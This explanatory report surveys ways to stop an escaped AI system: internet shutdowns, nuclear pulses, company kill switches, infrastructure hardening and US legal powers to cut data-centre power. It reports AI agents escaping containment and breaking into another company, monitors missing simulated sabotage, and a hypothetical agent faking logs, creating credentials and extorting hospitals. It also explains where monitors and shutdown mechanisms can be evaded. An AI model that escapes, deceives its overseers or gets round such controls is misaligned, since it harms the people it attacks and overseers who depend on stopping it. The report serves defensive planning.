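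He chose these options because they might work worldwide and one country might be able to carry them out quickly without consulting others. He therefore leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, and does not consider deterring or persuading the AI. He also excludes air strikes on power or computing facilities because he thinks they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

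Vermeer defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since his definition does not require that control be hard to regain. But he applies it only to the most extreme incidents, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, is embedded in important systems, and can keep running without human maintenance. The authorities have also already established that it is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. The paper therefore assumes that detection and verification have succeeded, which probably makes the responders' task easier than it would be in a real incident.

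For each option, Vermeer lists the conditions it would need to work and judges whether they are realistic. He ran no experiments or simulations and gives no probabilities. The method is still informative, because a plan that depends on several conditions can be unlikely to work even when each one is plausible. If a plan needs four independent conditions and each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 24%.

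A drawback is that the method treats success as all or nothing. If an assumption such as "the AI cannot find another route" is only partly true, the plan might slow the AI down without stopping it.

### Why an internet shutdown would be partial

The internet consists of many thousands of networks, which phone companies, universities, cloud providers and others run independently. Routing determines the path data takes across them. Each network sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass this on, and no central office decides the paths. A small group of very large providers forms the backbone that connects the rest.

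To stop routing worldwide, the US government would need to control nearly all the backbone providers at once. It might be able to cut the United States off from other countries by ordering providers on its own territory to act, but Vermeer thinks most of the large providers are probably abroad. Networks also follow different policies, and automatic monitoring would probably detect such a large disturbance and start to reverse it. Meanwhile, a very capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller and private networks.

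The domain name system translates the names that people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore considers the system an easier target than routing.

However, losing the directory might not matter much to an AI. Computers all over the world store copies of the directory's records, so names would keep working for a while, though Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Even then, anyone who knew the right numerical addresses could still connect. An AI could keep its own list of these addresses, whereas most people have never needed to know one. This kind of shutdown could therefore disrupt people's use of the internet more than the AI's.

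Physically disconnecting the equipment would be more thorough, since no software can send data through an unplugged cable, but there is a lot of equipment to disconnect. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 exchange points. Undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in use or planned. Disconnecting all of this would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between countries.

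Traffic is unevenly distributed, so closing a small share of the exchange points and cables could disrupt most of it. But connections within countries, satellite links and large companies' private networks would survive. Vermeer concludes that even the loss of every exchange point would probably slow global traffic rather than halt it.

None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupies. People would have to do that separately and organise it without the internet, while coping with the shutdown's other effects. Industrial control systems, banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all depend on the internet to some degree. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared for this, and harm to people that depends on which services fail and for how long.

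### Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth sends out a burst of electromagnetic energy that can affect a very large area. The burst begins with an extremely fast pulse, which can induce high voltages in wires and circuits. A much slower effect follows, which interacts with the Earth's magnetic field and could do catastrophic damage to power grids. Vermeer is mainly interested in the fast pulse because it could damage the electronics an AI runs on.

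At its strongest, the fast pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long would then pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more, so devices attached to long cables are in greater danger.

A windowless, metal-clad building would make the field inside about ten times weaker, so the same conductor would pick up around 50 volts. Brick and concrete would weaken it less, but still significantly. Many devices have some built-in protection against static electricity, which would also help against the pulse. Vermeer suspects that the construction of large data centres shields them particularly well, which would make the pulse least reliable against the machines it was meant to destroy.

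He sees no practical way to resolve this uncertainty, because only a real pulse would show how a city would be affected. Laboratory tests can expose particular equipment to a strong field, but the result in a city depends on countless details, such as which way the wires run and whether a device is switched on.

Each burst would also produce a strong field over only a limited area. A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but over most of that area the field would be less than half its maximum strength. It would exceed three-quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Portugal. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at this strength would take 50 to 100 bursts, and that covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. Vermeer worked out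 these rough figures from a graph in a 2010 technical report, but a global pulse would still be hard to achieve unless they were wrong by a very large factor. The bursts would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

Responders would need fewer weapons if they knew where the AI was and aimed only at those places. But they could then probably use something less destructive, such as switching off the power to the data centres. If they did not know where it was, they would have to cover so much territory that the number of weapons needed would become a problem. It is hard to think of a situation in which an electromagnetic pulse would be both practical and the best choice.

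Another objection is that this option could start a nuclear war. Other governments would see the United States launching nuclear weapons that would cripple their infrastructure. Without a credible explanation, this would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might retaliate. The United States could warn them and ask for their agreement, but then the option would no longer be quick or unilateral, which was the main reason for considering it.

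Even without retaliation, the pulse might harm people more than the AI. Vermeer argues that it makes sense only if it damages the AI's ability to threaten humanity more than humanity's ability to fight back. People would lose much of their electricity, communications and computing, which they might need to fight whatever was left of the AI. The AI might survive in shielded robots or restore itself from backups, and this is more likely in Vermeer's scenario because he assumes an AI that can manage without human maintainers. A blackout would do more damage to an AI that still needed people to run its power stations, but people would also have less destructive ways to stop it.

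### What follows from Vermeer's analysis

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis to make other responses possible. Vermeer also concludes that prevention is all the more important because there may be no good way to deal with such an AI.

The first conclusion is well supported for the internet and for nuclear pulses. In both cases, the physical or political obstacles, such as the number of cables or other countries' nuclear weapons, would be hard to change during an emergency. Vermeer rates AI tools as relatively more promising, but he bases this only on tools that someone might build. He also suggests combining the options. For example, responders might release AI tools first, then disrupt the internet to keep the rogue AI from spreading again, and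 use a pulse only if everything else had failed. The order matters because tools that spread through the internet could not reach many machines after a shutdown.

But Vermeer studied only unilateral responses with global reach, so the conclusion does not cover most of what a government would try first. The paper does not show that a system in five data centres cannot be contained, and Vermeer does not claim that it does.

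His second conclusion is that if one country cannot do the job alone, the authorities will have to rely on many local, regional and national measures, which they can carry out quickly only if they have agreed on them beforehand. This seems right, but he infers it from the failure of unilateral action and does not examine whether the coordinated measures would succeed.

Preparation could also make a shutdown more feasible. Vermeer writes that disconnecting the exchange points is probably infeasible unless people substantially rebuild the internet to allow prompt disconnection. Governments could in principle pay for this capability, but it would be dangerous because anyone who took control of it, possibly including the rogue AI, could shut down the internet at will. A switch operated by hand at each site would be safer from remote attack but slower to use.

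### How much a partial disruption could achieve

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, accepts that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, but argues that responders could disrupt an AI system without one. He concedes that the AI would probably continue to spread around the world. In his scheme, cutting networks is a Class 1 measure. He mentions nuclear pulses only as a possible way to bring about the much more destructive conditions of Class 2.

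He doesn't say how much disruption would be enough, which probably depends on what the AI is using the network for. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long sending this model or a short message would take over a fast connection and over one a thousand times slower (the speeds are invented).

| | At 1 billion bits a second | At 1 million bits a second |
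|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole model | About 2 hours 13 minutes | About 93 days |
| Sending a message of 1,000 words | Almost instantly | About a twentieth of a second |

Slowing the network would therefore greatly delay the AI in copying itself to new places, though the delay would be shorter for smaller models. It would hardly affect copies that only need to exchange instructions, but it would hamper a model whose parts ran on many separate devices, since the parts would have to exchange data constantly. A copy that had already reached a region could keep multiplying there over local connections that nobody had cut.

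A partial disruption is thus most useful early on, when the AI has reached only a few places. It could give responders days or weeks to find and isolate the machines involved. It helps less once copies exist on every continent, because there is less further spread to prevent.

The harm to people would depend on how the disruption worked. A card payment or a message between hospitals needs very little data, so many essential services could keep going on a slow network. But closing the largest exchange points would slow some users more than others. Traffic would crowd onto the remaining routes, where a hospital's message might have to compete with millions of people trying to watch the news. Operators would need to set up a way to give essential services priority in advance. They would also have to stop the AI from disguising its traffic as a hospital's.

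Gruetzemacher is less optimistic about the effects of a real outage. He warns that because supply chains rely heavily on digital systems, a disruption lasting days could cause tremendous shocks or even a complete breakdown of supply. His scheme keeps the response proportionate to the incident, so authorities could justify less damaging forms of disruption sooner.

A network cut could also let the authorities end a power cut, which is a worse measure. Gruetzemacher suggests that if they had switched off electricity to stop an AI, they might disconnect the networks before turning the power back on. Heating and water pumps would then work again while the AI remained contained. This could work only if the AI depended on networks that the authorities could keep closed.

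### Stop mechanisms inside companies

An AI system is far easier to stop while it is still running on its developer's computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, reports that even then there is "no single plug to pull", because powerful systems run on many machines at once. Companies are therefore combining monitoring, rules for pausing a system, and ways to take away the resources it uses.

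OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedures the company rebuilt after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity as it produces text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

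Under this rule, the staff must justify letting the model continue. If they cannot agree, or cannot tell what the model is doing, they should stop it. Pausing one training run does little harm outside the company, so it makes sense to pause on weak evidence. However, the monitoring takes a lot of computing, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the amount used by the activity it monitors.

According to Axios, OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after studying the attack. An alert is also useful only if the model then stops. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September the monitoring system detected another escape within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. But the automatic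 shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI has since introduced a central system for stopping the models in its research facilities. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system had been in place and worked on 20 September, and staff had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the whole process would have taken less than 20 minutes. The system also stops all output if it fails, as Gruetzemacher recommends for circuit breakers.

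The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to two members of Congress on 2 September about its work on automated shutdown, and that it eventually aims for a fully autonomous procedure for severe issues, which would remove the human decision. By November it had automated at least one such case. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the company's research work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is a good trigger for an automatic stop because a model in an isolated environment has no legitimate reason to be online.

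All of this depends on detection, which is less reliable than a 35-second stop might suggest. Anthropic uses AI systems to monitor other AI systems for sabotage. These monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. According to Axios, Anthropic's risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives results from running the monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, caught 12 in some trials and caught eight every time, so the average chance of detecting an attack in any one trial was between 23% and 47%. The research nonprofit METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

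People designed these attacks to be difficult, so they provide little evidence of how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour. But difficult cases are the relevant ones for an adversarial loss of control, because a model trying to escape would presumably choose a method it expected the monitoring to miss.

Businesses also need a way to stop the AI agents they use, and MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything running under a company's account. It blocks the credentials that an agent needs to get into other systems. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of an agent that depends on those credentials, but one that had stolen others or copied itself to different machines could keep running.

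The same limit applies to every shutdown mechanism that a company controls. OpenAI can halt a model in its own research facilities in seconds, but it can't do this to a copy on someone else's computer. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes a proposed US law that would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to shut down their models, but the law could not make those means work on copies that had left the developers' systems.

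In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed building a mechanism into advanced AI chips that would let them run only with a valid licence, which would have to be renewed. If an AI system stole computing time in another country, the authorities could let the licences for those chips lapse without having to find the building or cut its power. This would avoid much of the collateral damage that Vermeer's options would cause. But the think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every advanced chip. An escaped system could still use chips sold without the mechanism for as long as they kept working.

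## Engineering arguments for hardening infrastructure against a superior attacker

Shutdown plans take resources away from an AI system that has already escaped. Another approach is to harden the infrastructure it might attack, rebuilding it so that even a very capable attacker has fewer reliable ways to seize or disable it. The main worry is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or organisation, would get around any defences people built.

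Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 study for RAND, argue that defenders can build on limits that apply to every attacker, so they don't have to outthink a superior one. For example, no attacker, however intelligent, can guess a truly random number better than chance. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this approach as a hypothesis that engineers still have to test. They aim to make attacks take more time and resources and to raise the chance that someone notices one in time, but they don't promise a perfect defence.

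The study builds on RAND work by Geist and Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). It uses three kinds of limits: problems that take too long to compute, information that an attacker cannot obtain, and physical barriers. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that AI progress might keep accelerating, but that this would not make a superintelligence omnipotent.

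A limit protects only one component of a safeguard. Security engineers call such a component, for example a random secret key, a primitive. A protocol uses primitives, for example by having a power plant obey only commands that carry a code made with that key. Practices, such as storing the key in a safe, keep the protocol workable. A threat model describes what the attacker can do, for example that it can read every email but not open the safe.

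According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), an AI is unlikely to break a hard limit and would more probably find an unexpected way to invalidate the assumptions around the limit, or around the system that relies on it. So for each safeguard, we need to ask what else has to be true for it to work.

### Problems that take too long to compute

Most encryption relies on calculations that nobody could finish in time. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than five trillion years on average to find the right one by guessing, however intelligent the attacker.

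But a superior attacker might not have to guess encryption keys. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind everyday encryption have no shortcut, so its protection partly depends on the assumption that no one will find one. In 2026, AI systems gave people reasons to be less confident in that assumption.

One reason is that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had independently disproved the exponential time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the underlying problem, which is to find out whether some combination of values makes a logical expression with n true-or-false variables true. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, in the worst case, any method must take time that grows exponentially with n.

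This does not endanger any existing key. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) says the result does not prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

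*10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory gives no practical bounds on what AI can do, because its results mainly concern fully general methods applied to ever larger problems. This is a fair point, and it also means that the hypothesis never guaranteed the safety of any particular code and that refuting it broke none. The refutation still matters for hardening because researchers had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years before AI overturned it.

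The US National Security Agency later gave a more direct warning, urging government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026). AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government cybersecurity agencies also said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are without knowing what they are.

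The recommended replacement is post-quantum encryption, designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency published the first standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for switching, some as late as 2035. These methods also depend on unproved assumptions, so an AI might find a new shortcut that breaks them. Engineers can reduce the risk by encrypting a message with two unrelated methods, since an attacker would then have to break both.

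### Information that an attacker cannot obtain

Some encryption, such as the one-time pad, remains secure even against unlimited computing power. To send a four-letter command to a power plant, an operator shifts each letter along the alphabet by a random amount from a list that only she and the plant have, then destroys that part of the list. For any message an attacker intercepts, one possible list turns it into OPEN and another, equally likely, turns it into SHUT, so the attacker learns only the length of the command.

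In a thought experiment by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. Alice and Bob add protections as AIvan becomes more capable. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment with metal so that no radio signals leak out, and adopt post-quantum encryption. Once AIvan can invent new physics, their last line of defence is a one-time pad made from true randomness.

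The mathematics of the one-time pad is sound, but the pad works only if people make and use it correctly. The Soviet Union used one-time pads during the Second World War, but some of the pages were duplicates. American codebreakers found the repeats and read parts of about 3,000 messages.

A pad keeps a message secret but doesn't show who sent it. An attacker who guessed that the command was OPEN could shift the letters again so that the plant received SHUT. The operator must therefore add an authentication code, which can also be secure against unlimited computing power. With a 40-bit code, a forger would have about one chance in a trillion per attempt. Someone must also carry the pads to the plant, which is feasible for a few emergency commands but not for ordinary internet traffic.

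Other information is out of reach because nobody can measure the world precisely enough. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues from chaotic systems, in which uncertainty grows exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. Defenders could exploit this by making an attack depend on events that are hard to predict. However, attackers can adjust their plans as they go. An AI planning to strike a power grid during a storm could wait for one instead of predicting it a month ahead.

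### Barriers that software cannot cross

A computer with no network connection, which engineers call "air-gapped", cannot receive a command over the internet. Metal shielding blocks radio signals. A hand-operated switch that physically disconnects a generator works regardless of what the control software is doing.

The shutdown control that Gruetzemacher wants at every large power plant would be a switch of this kind. He would also require two people with physical credentials to approve a restart. Otherwise, an AI that needed the electricity could undo the shutdown by sending a forged order to a single operator.

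For autonomous robots, he would instead require regular cryptographic permission from equipment under human control, enforced in hardware so that no software could override it. For example, a chip in each robot might cut power to the motors unless it had received a valid permit in the past 24 hours. If people lost control of the robots, they could stop issuing permits, and every robot would stop within a day without anyone having to find it.

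Shorter permits would stop the robots sooner, but a brief fault in the permit system might then disable robots that a hospital relied on. The scheme would not stop robots built without the chip, which an AI in control of a factory could make. It also depends on encryption and on the people who issue the permits, so a failure of either could defeat it.

Gruetzemacher assumes for these examples that systems secure today would also withstand a superintelligence. The history of air gaps gives reason to doubt this. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. The air gap blocked signals, but the plant was still sabotaged. The attackers were human, and a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well.

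### Working through a power plant

Gruetzemacher, following Vermeer and Heitzenrater, wants engineers to block the attacks that would work reliably, so that an AI has to rely on ones that might fail. The table applies this to an imaginary power plant.

| Way in | How to close it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The office network, which receives readings from the control system | A one-way optical link that carries data out and has no return path | A contractor adds a second connection for convenience |
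| Wireless equipment | Removing it and shielding the control room | Someone brings in a phone |
| Software updates and USB drives | Testing them on a separate machine before two people approve them | The tests miss a hidden flaw |
| Faulty or tampered parts | Buying critical parts from different manufacturers | The manufacturers used the same faulty chip |
| Staff | Requiring several people to act together | The AI persuades enough of them |

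Firewalls and passwords are missing from the middle column because they rely on software, which AI has become very good at attacking. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI work in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used Linux operating system that let a program with limited rights gain more control over a computer. The AI also drafted repairs, so defenders benefit too. But a repair only helps once someone installs it, and power plants often run old control equipment that is difficult to update.

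An attacker could still persuade people even if every technical route were closed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", or ways around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that a failed attempt might expose the attacker. In informal experiments in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. Some gatekeepers did and others did not, which suggests that persuasion is a real danger but not a reliable method, at least when the persuader is human.

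One defence is to split a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone can learn nothing about it. An AI would then have to persuade at least two people to reveal their points. Similar schemes can require three or more.

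Here is a rough calculation for a plant where three people must cooperate (the probabilities are invented). Each person the AI approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 50% chance of reporting it, and a 40% chance of ignoring it. The AI can keep approaching new people, but it fails as soon as anyone reports it. Its chance of persuading all three is then

(0.1 ÷ 0.6)³ = 1/216, or about 0.5%

This is reassuring for one plant, but if the AI tried the same thing at 200 plants that did not warn one another, it would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at one or more. If a single report alerted every plant, that chance would fall back to at most 0.5%. How quickly plants share warnings can therefore matter as much as how well each one trains its staff.

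The calculation assumes that the three people decide independently. A convincing fake video call from the plant's director might persuade all of them at once, which could raise the chance of success to about one in six. Nobody knows what the probabilities would be for a superintelligence.

Errors in construction may be more dangerous than persuasion. An AI could study the plant's designs or experiment on its own copy of the equipment without alerting anyone. Defenders might think a hidden flaw unlikely, but an attacker who had found one could be almost certain of being able to exploit it. An AI that had helped design the equipment might even have planted the flaw deliberately. An independent inspection would help, provided the inspectors did not rely on the same AI.

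### Engineering out the worst consequences

Defenders can never be sure they have listed every way an attacker could get in. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has developed a method called consequence-driven engineering that starts instead with the damage an attack could cause. Engineers identify the functions that a plant must not lose and work out exactly how it performs them. They then change the design so that no digital command can cause the worst failures.

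Software that controls a steam turbine might be able to spin it until it breaks apart. A mechanical trip can prevent this. When the shaft turns too fast, a spring-loaded bolt moves outwards and releases a valve that cuts off the steam. An attacker in full control of the software could still stop the turbine and cause a blackout, but operators would have a working turbine to restart. Replacing a destroyed one could take many months.

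Steffenson, who manages related research at the laboratory, thinks infrastructure operators can no longer rely on fixing flaws faster than attackers find them. He would keep fixing flaws but also reduce what attackers can reach, without disconnecting everything. He also argues that redesign is becoming more cost-competitive as constant monitoring and repair get more expensive, though he gives no figures.

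This method works best against sabotage. A rogue AI might instead want the plant to keep running because it needed the electricity. The mechanical trip would then make no difference, and people would need the hand-operated shutdown control. But an AI that wanted a blackout could try to trick people into using that control. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown would make this harder, but would also slow the response to a real emergency.

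### How much people could harden, and how soon

If hardening worked, it would have an advantage over safeguards inside AI models or developers' laboratories, because it would not depend on who controlled the model. Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, but this would not allow them to remove a mechanical trip from someone else's power plant. The trip would give the same protection against a rogue AI as against a person using one, whoever had developed the model.

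One objection is that there is not enough time. Redesigning infrastructure takes years, and engineers would have to reassess many safeguards each time AI became more capable. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within months, they could not keep up. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise concludes that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. The objection is strongest against safeguards that rely on software or unproved mathematical assumptions, because one discovery could undermine them. A mechanical trip or a one-way link would be less exposed to such discoveries, but people would have to install it beforehand.

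The scale of the task is a more serious difficulty. An AI could try to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poison food or water, or turn self-driving cars against people. If defenders secured 95% of 1,000 dangerous sites, 50 would still be exposed, and an AI trying to frighten a government into surrendering might need only one.

A lasting takeover would be harder than causing a catastrophe, because the AI would have to keep control of the infrastructure it depended on while people fought back. Securing even half of the power supply could make this much harder. Partial hardening is therefore more likely to make a loss of control reversible than to prevent a catastrophe. It would help less against an AI that could invent unforeseen weapons or build its own power supply, because such an AI would not need the hardened infrastructure.

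It is also unclear who would pay for hardening. Gruetzemacher considers it politically easier than slowing AI development, which is contentious. But Steffenson points out that the companies most exposed to sabotage, in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, have strong short-term reasons to stay connected. Connections save money every day, whereas the benefits of resilience are hard to measure until a disaster happens. Governments may therefore have to require hardening by law.

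Such a law could still set too low a standard. Gruetzemacher warns against designing these protections with only human attackers in mind. For example, a rule that two managers must approve a restart would provide little protection against an AI if both could approve it by email.

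## Legal reviews of who could stop an AI system by cutting its power

A shutdown switch is useful only if someone has the authority to order its use. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US have a quick, lawful way to cut the power to a data centre running an escaped AI system. President Trump has been more confident. According to Axios, he said that we "always have something to stop them".

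The paper covers only US law and only the sites where people run finished models. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites. Colgan and colleagues use RAND's broad definition of loss of control and separate it from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, where the authorities can give orders to an owner who still controls the system.

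### When a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues place a power cut last in a series of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
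| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

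Colgan and colleagues point out that an adversary would try to make the first five steps fail together. If each step had a 20% chance of failing independently of the others (an invented figure), all five would fail only about once in 3,000 incidents. But a system that sent its operators false monitoring data could defeat several steps at once, since nobody would see a reason to take them. It could also deceive or threaten the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

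Cutting the power is most relevant when a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that people can identify and no developer can stop it. In milder cases, the developer or data centre switches the system off. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

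Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

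This agent has to be able to break into hundreds of organisations but unable to set itself up on any of their computers. That is possible because an agent can hold many passwords without having access to its own weights, and a large model needs specialised chips that most hospitals don't have. But the gap between these two abilities will probably shrink as agents become more capable and good models come to run on cheaper machines.

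### Why an order could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail today. These include difficulty finding the agent, backup power at the data centre, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

To cut an AI agent's power, authorities must first find the building where it is running. A hospital under attack can see internet addresses, but these may belong to other hijacked computers. Even when investigators have the right address, a cloud provider may be able to run the same software at several sites. Cutting the power to a shared data centre would also shut down unrelated customers. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments keep track of computing resources, which would help with large clusters of chips but less with the small sites that are enough to run a trained model.

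Backup power is a harder problem, because data centres are built to keep running when they lose grid power. Batteries supply power for the first moments, until generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after their grid connection was cut.

Data centres also disconnect from the grid without being ordered to. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused a series of voltage dips, and about 60 data centres switched to their own supply, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) discusses a loss of more than 3,000 megawatts of data centre demand in Virginia. Such losses worry grid operators because a sudden drop in demand can destabilise the supply to everyone else. An operator told to disconnect a very large site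 might therefore want time to prepare.

Some data centres will have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7,600-megawatt site in West Texas that would run on its own gas-fired power. Thirty miles away, Microsoft and Chevron are developing another site of about 2,000 megawatts. To stop these sites from outside, officials would have to interrupt the gas supply, which would involve different companies and rules.

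The law is uncertain because the people who wrote electricity law were trying to keep the power on. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for activity inside a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. A utility can usually disconnect a customer whose wiring is about to start a fire, but the wiring in an AI data centre may be sound while the agent inside it attacks a hospital in another state.

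Federal emergency powers are also poorly suited to cutting off an AI system's electricity. The Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency, and secretaries have used this power to keep power stations open. A provision added in 2015 allows the secretary to issue orders to protect the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack. Government lawyers might be able to use this provision against an AI agent that was attacking the grid, but it would be much harder to apply to one that was extorting money from hospitals.

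Responsibility is also divided. State commissions regulate most local electricity supply, federal regulators oversee the long-distance grid, and hundreds of utilities own the equipment. An official who wanted to act would first have to work out which of these bodies to contact.

No US court has ruled on cutting power to stop an AI system, and the untested legal authority to do so may turn out to be valid. But the uncertainty is enough to cause delay, because a utility that disconnects a customer without clear authority could be liable for the damage.

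### One order from the decision to the switch

Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to get a shutdown if private companies will not act voluntarily. The table gives a timeline for one court order against the agent in their example. The times are invented, but the legal powers exist in US law.

| Hours since discovery | Who must act | Authority | Where the delay arises |
|---|---|---|---|
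| 0–6 | The FBI traces the agent to a data centre | Its powers to investigate computer crime | The agent hides behind hijacked machines |
| 6–9 | The FBI asks the firm and the data centre's operator to switch the machines off | None, though the operator's contract may allow it | The firm's logs look normal, and the operator fears a lawsuit |
| 9–17 | Justice Department lawyers ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order against both companies | A law that allows injunctions against fraud | The lawyers must document the harm and show that the law applies |
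| 17–20 | The utility disconnects the site | A further court order requiring it to help | Engineers must find the right lines and protect other customers |
| 20–68 | The operator stops the generators, or they run out of fuel | The restraining order | The operator resists, and the site has fuel for 48 hours |

Courts can move fairly fast. A federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. There is a precedent for using one against software. In 2011 the Justice Department obtained an order against Coreflood, a program that infected many computers and stole financial information. The court allowed the government to replace the servers that controlled the program and to send infected machines a command to stop it. But the investigators had time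 to prepare, and they were acting against human criminals rather than an AI system.

An AI agent would raise a new question about the fraud law, which applies to a "person" who is committing fraud or about to do so. The agent is not a legal person, and the firm does not know what the agent is doing. Lawyers could argue that the firm becomes responsible once the FBI has told it about the fraud, but a judge might want time to consider this. A search warrant could be quicker, since a federal judge can approve one by telephone and the FBI could then seize the machines as evidence. The FBI would still need to persuade the judge that someone had probably committed a crime.

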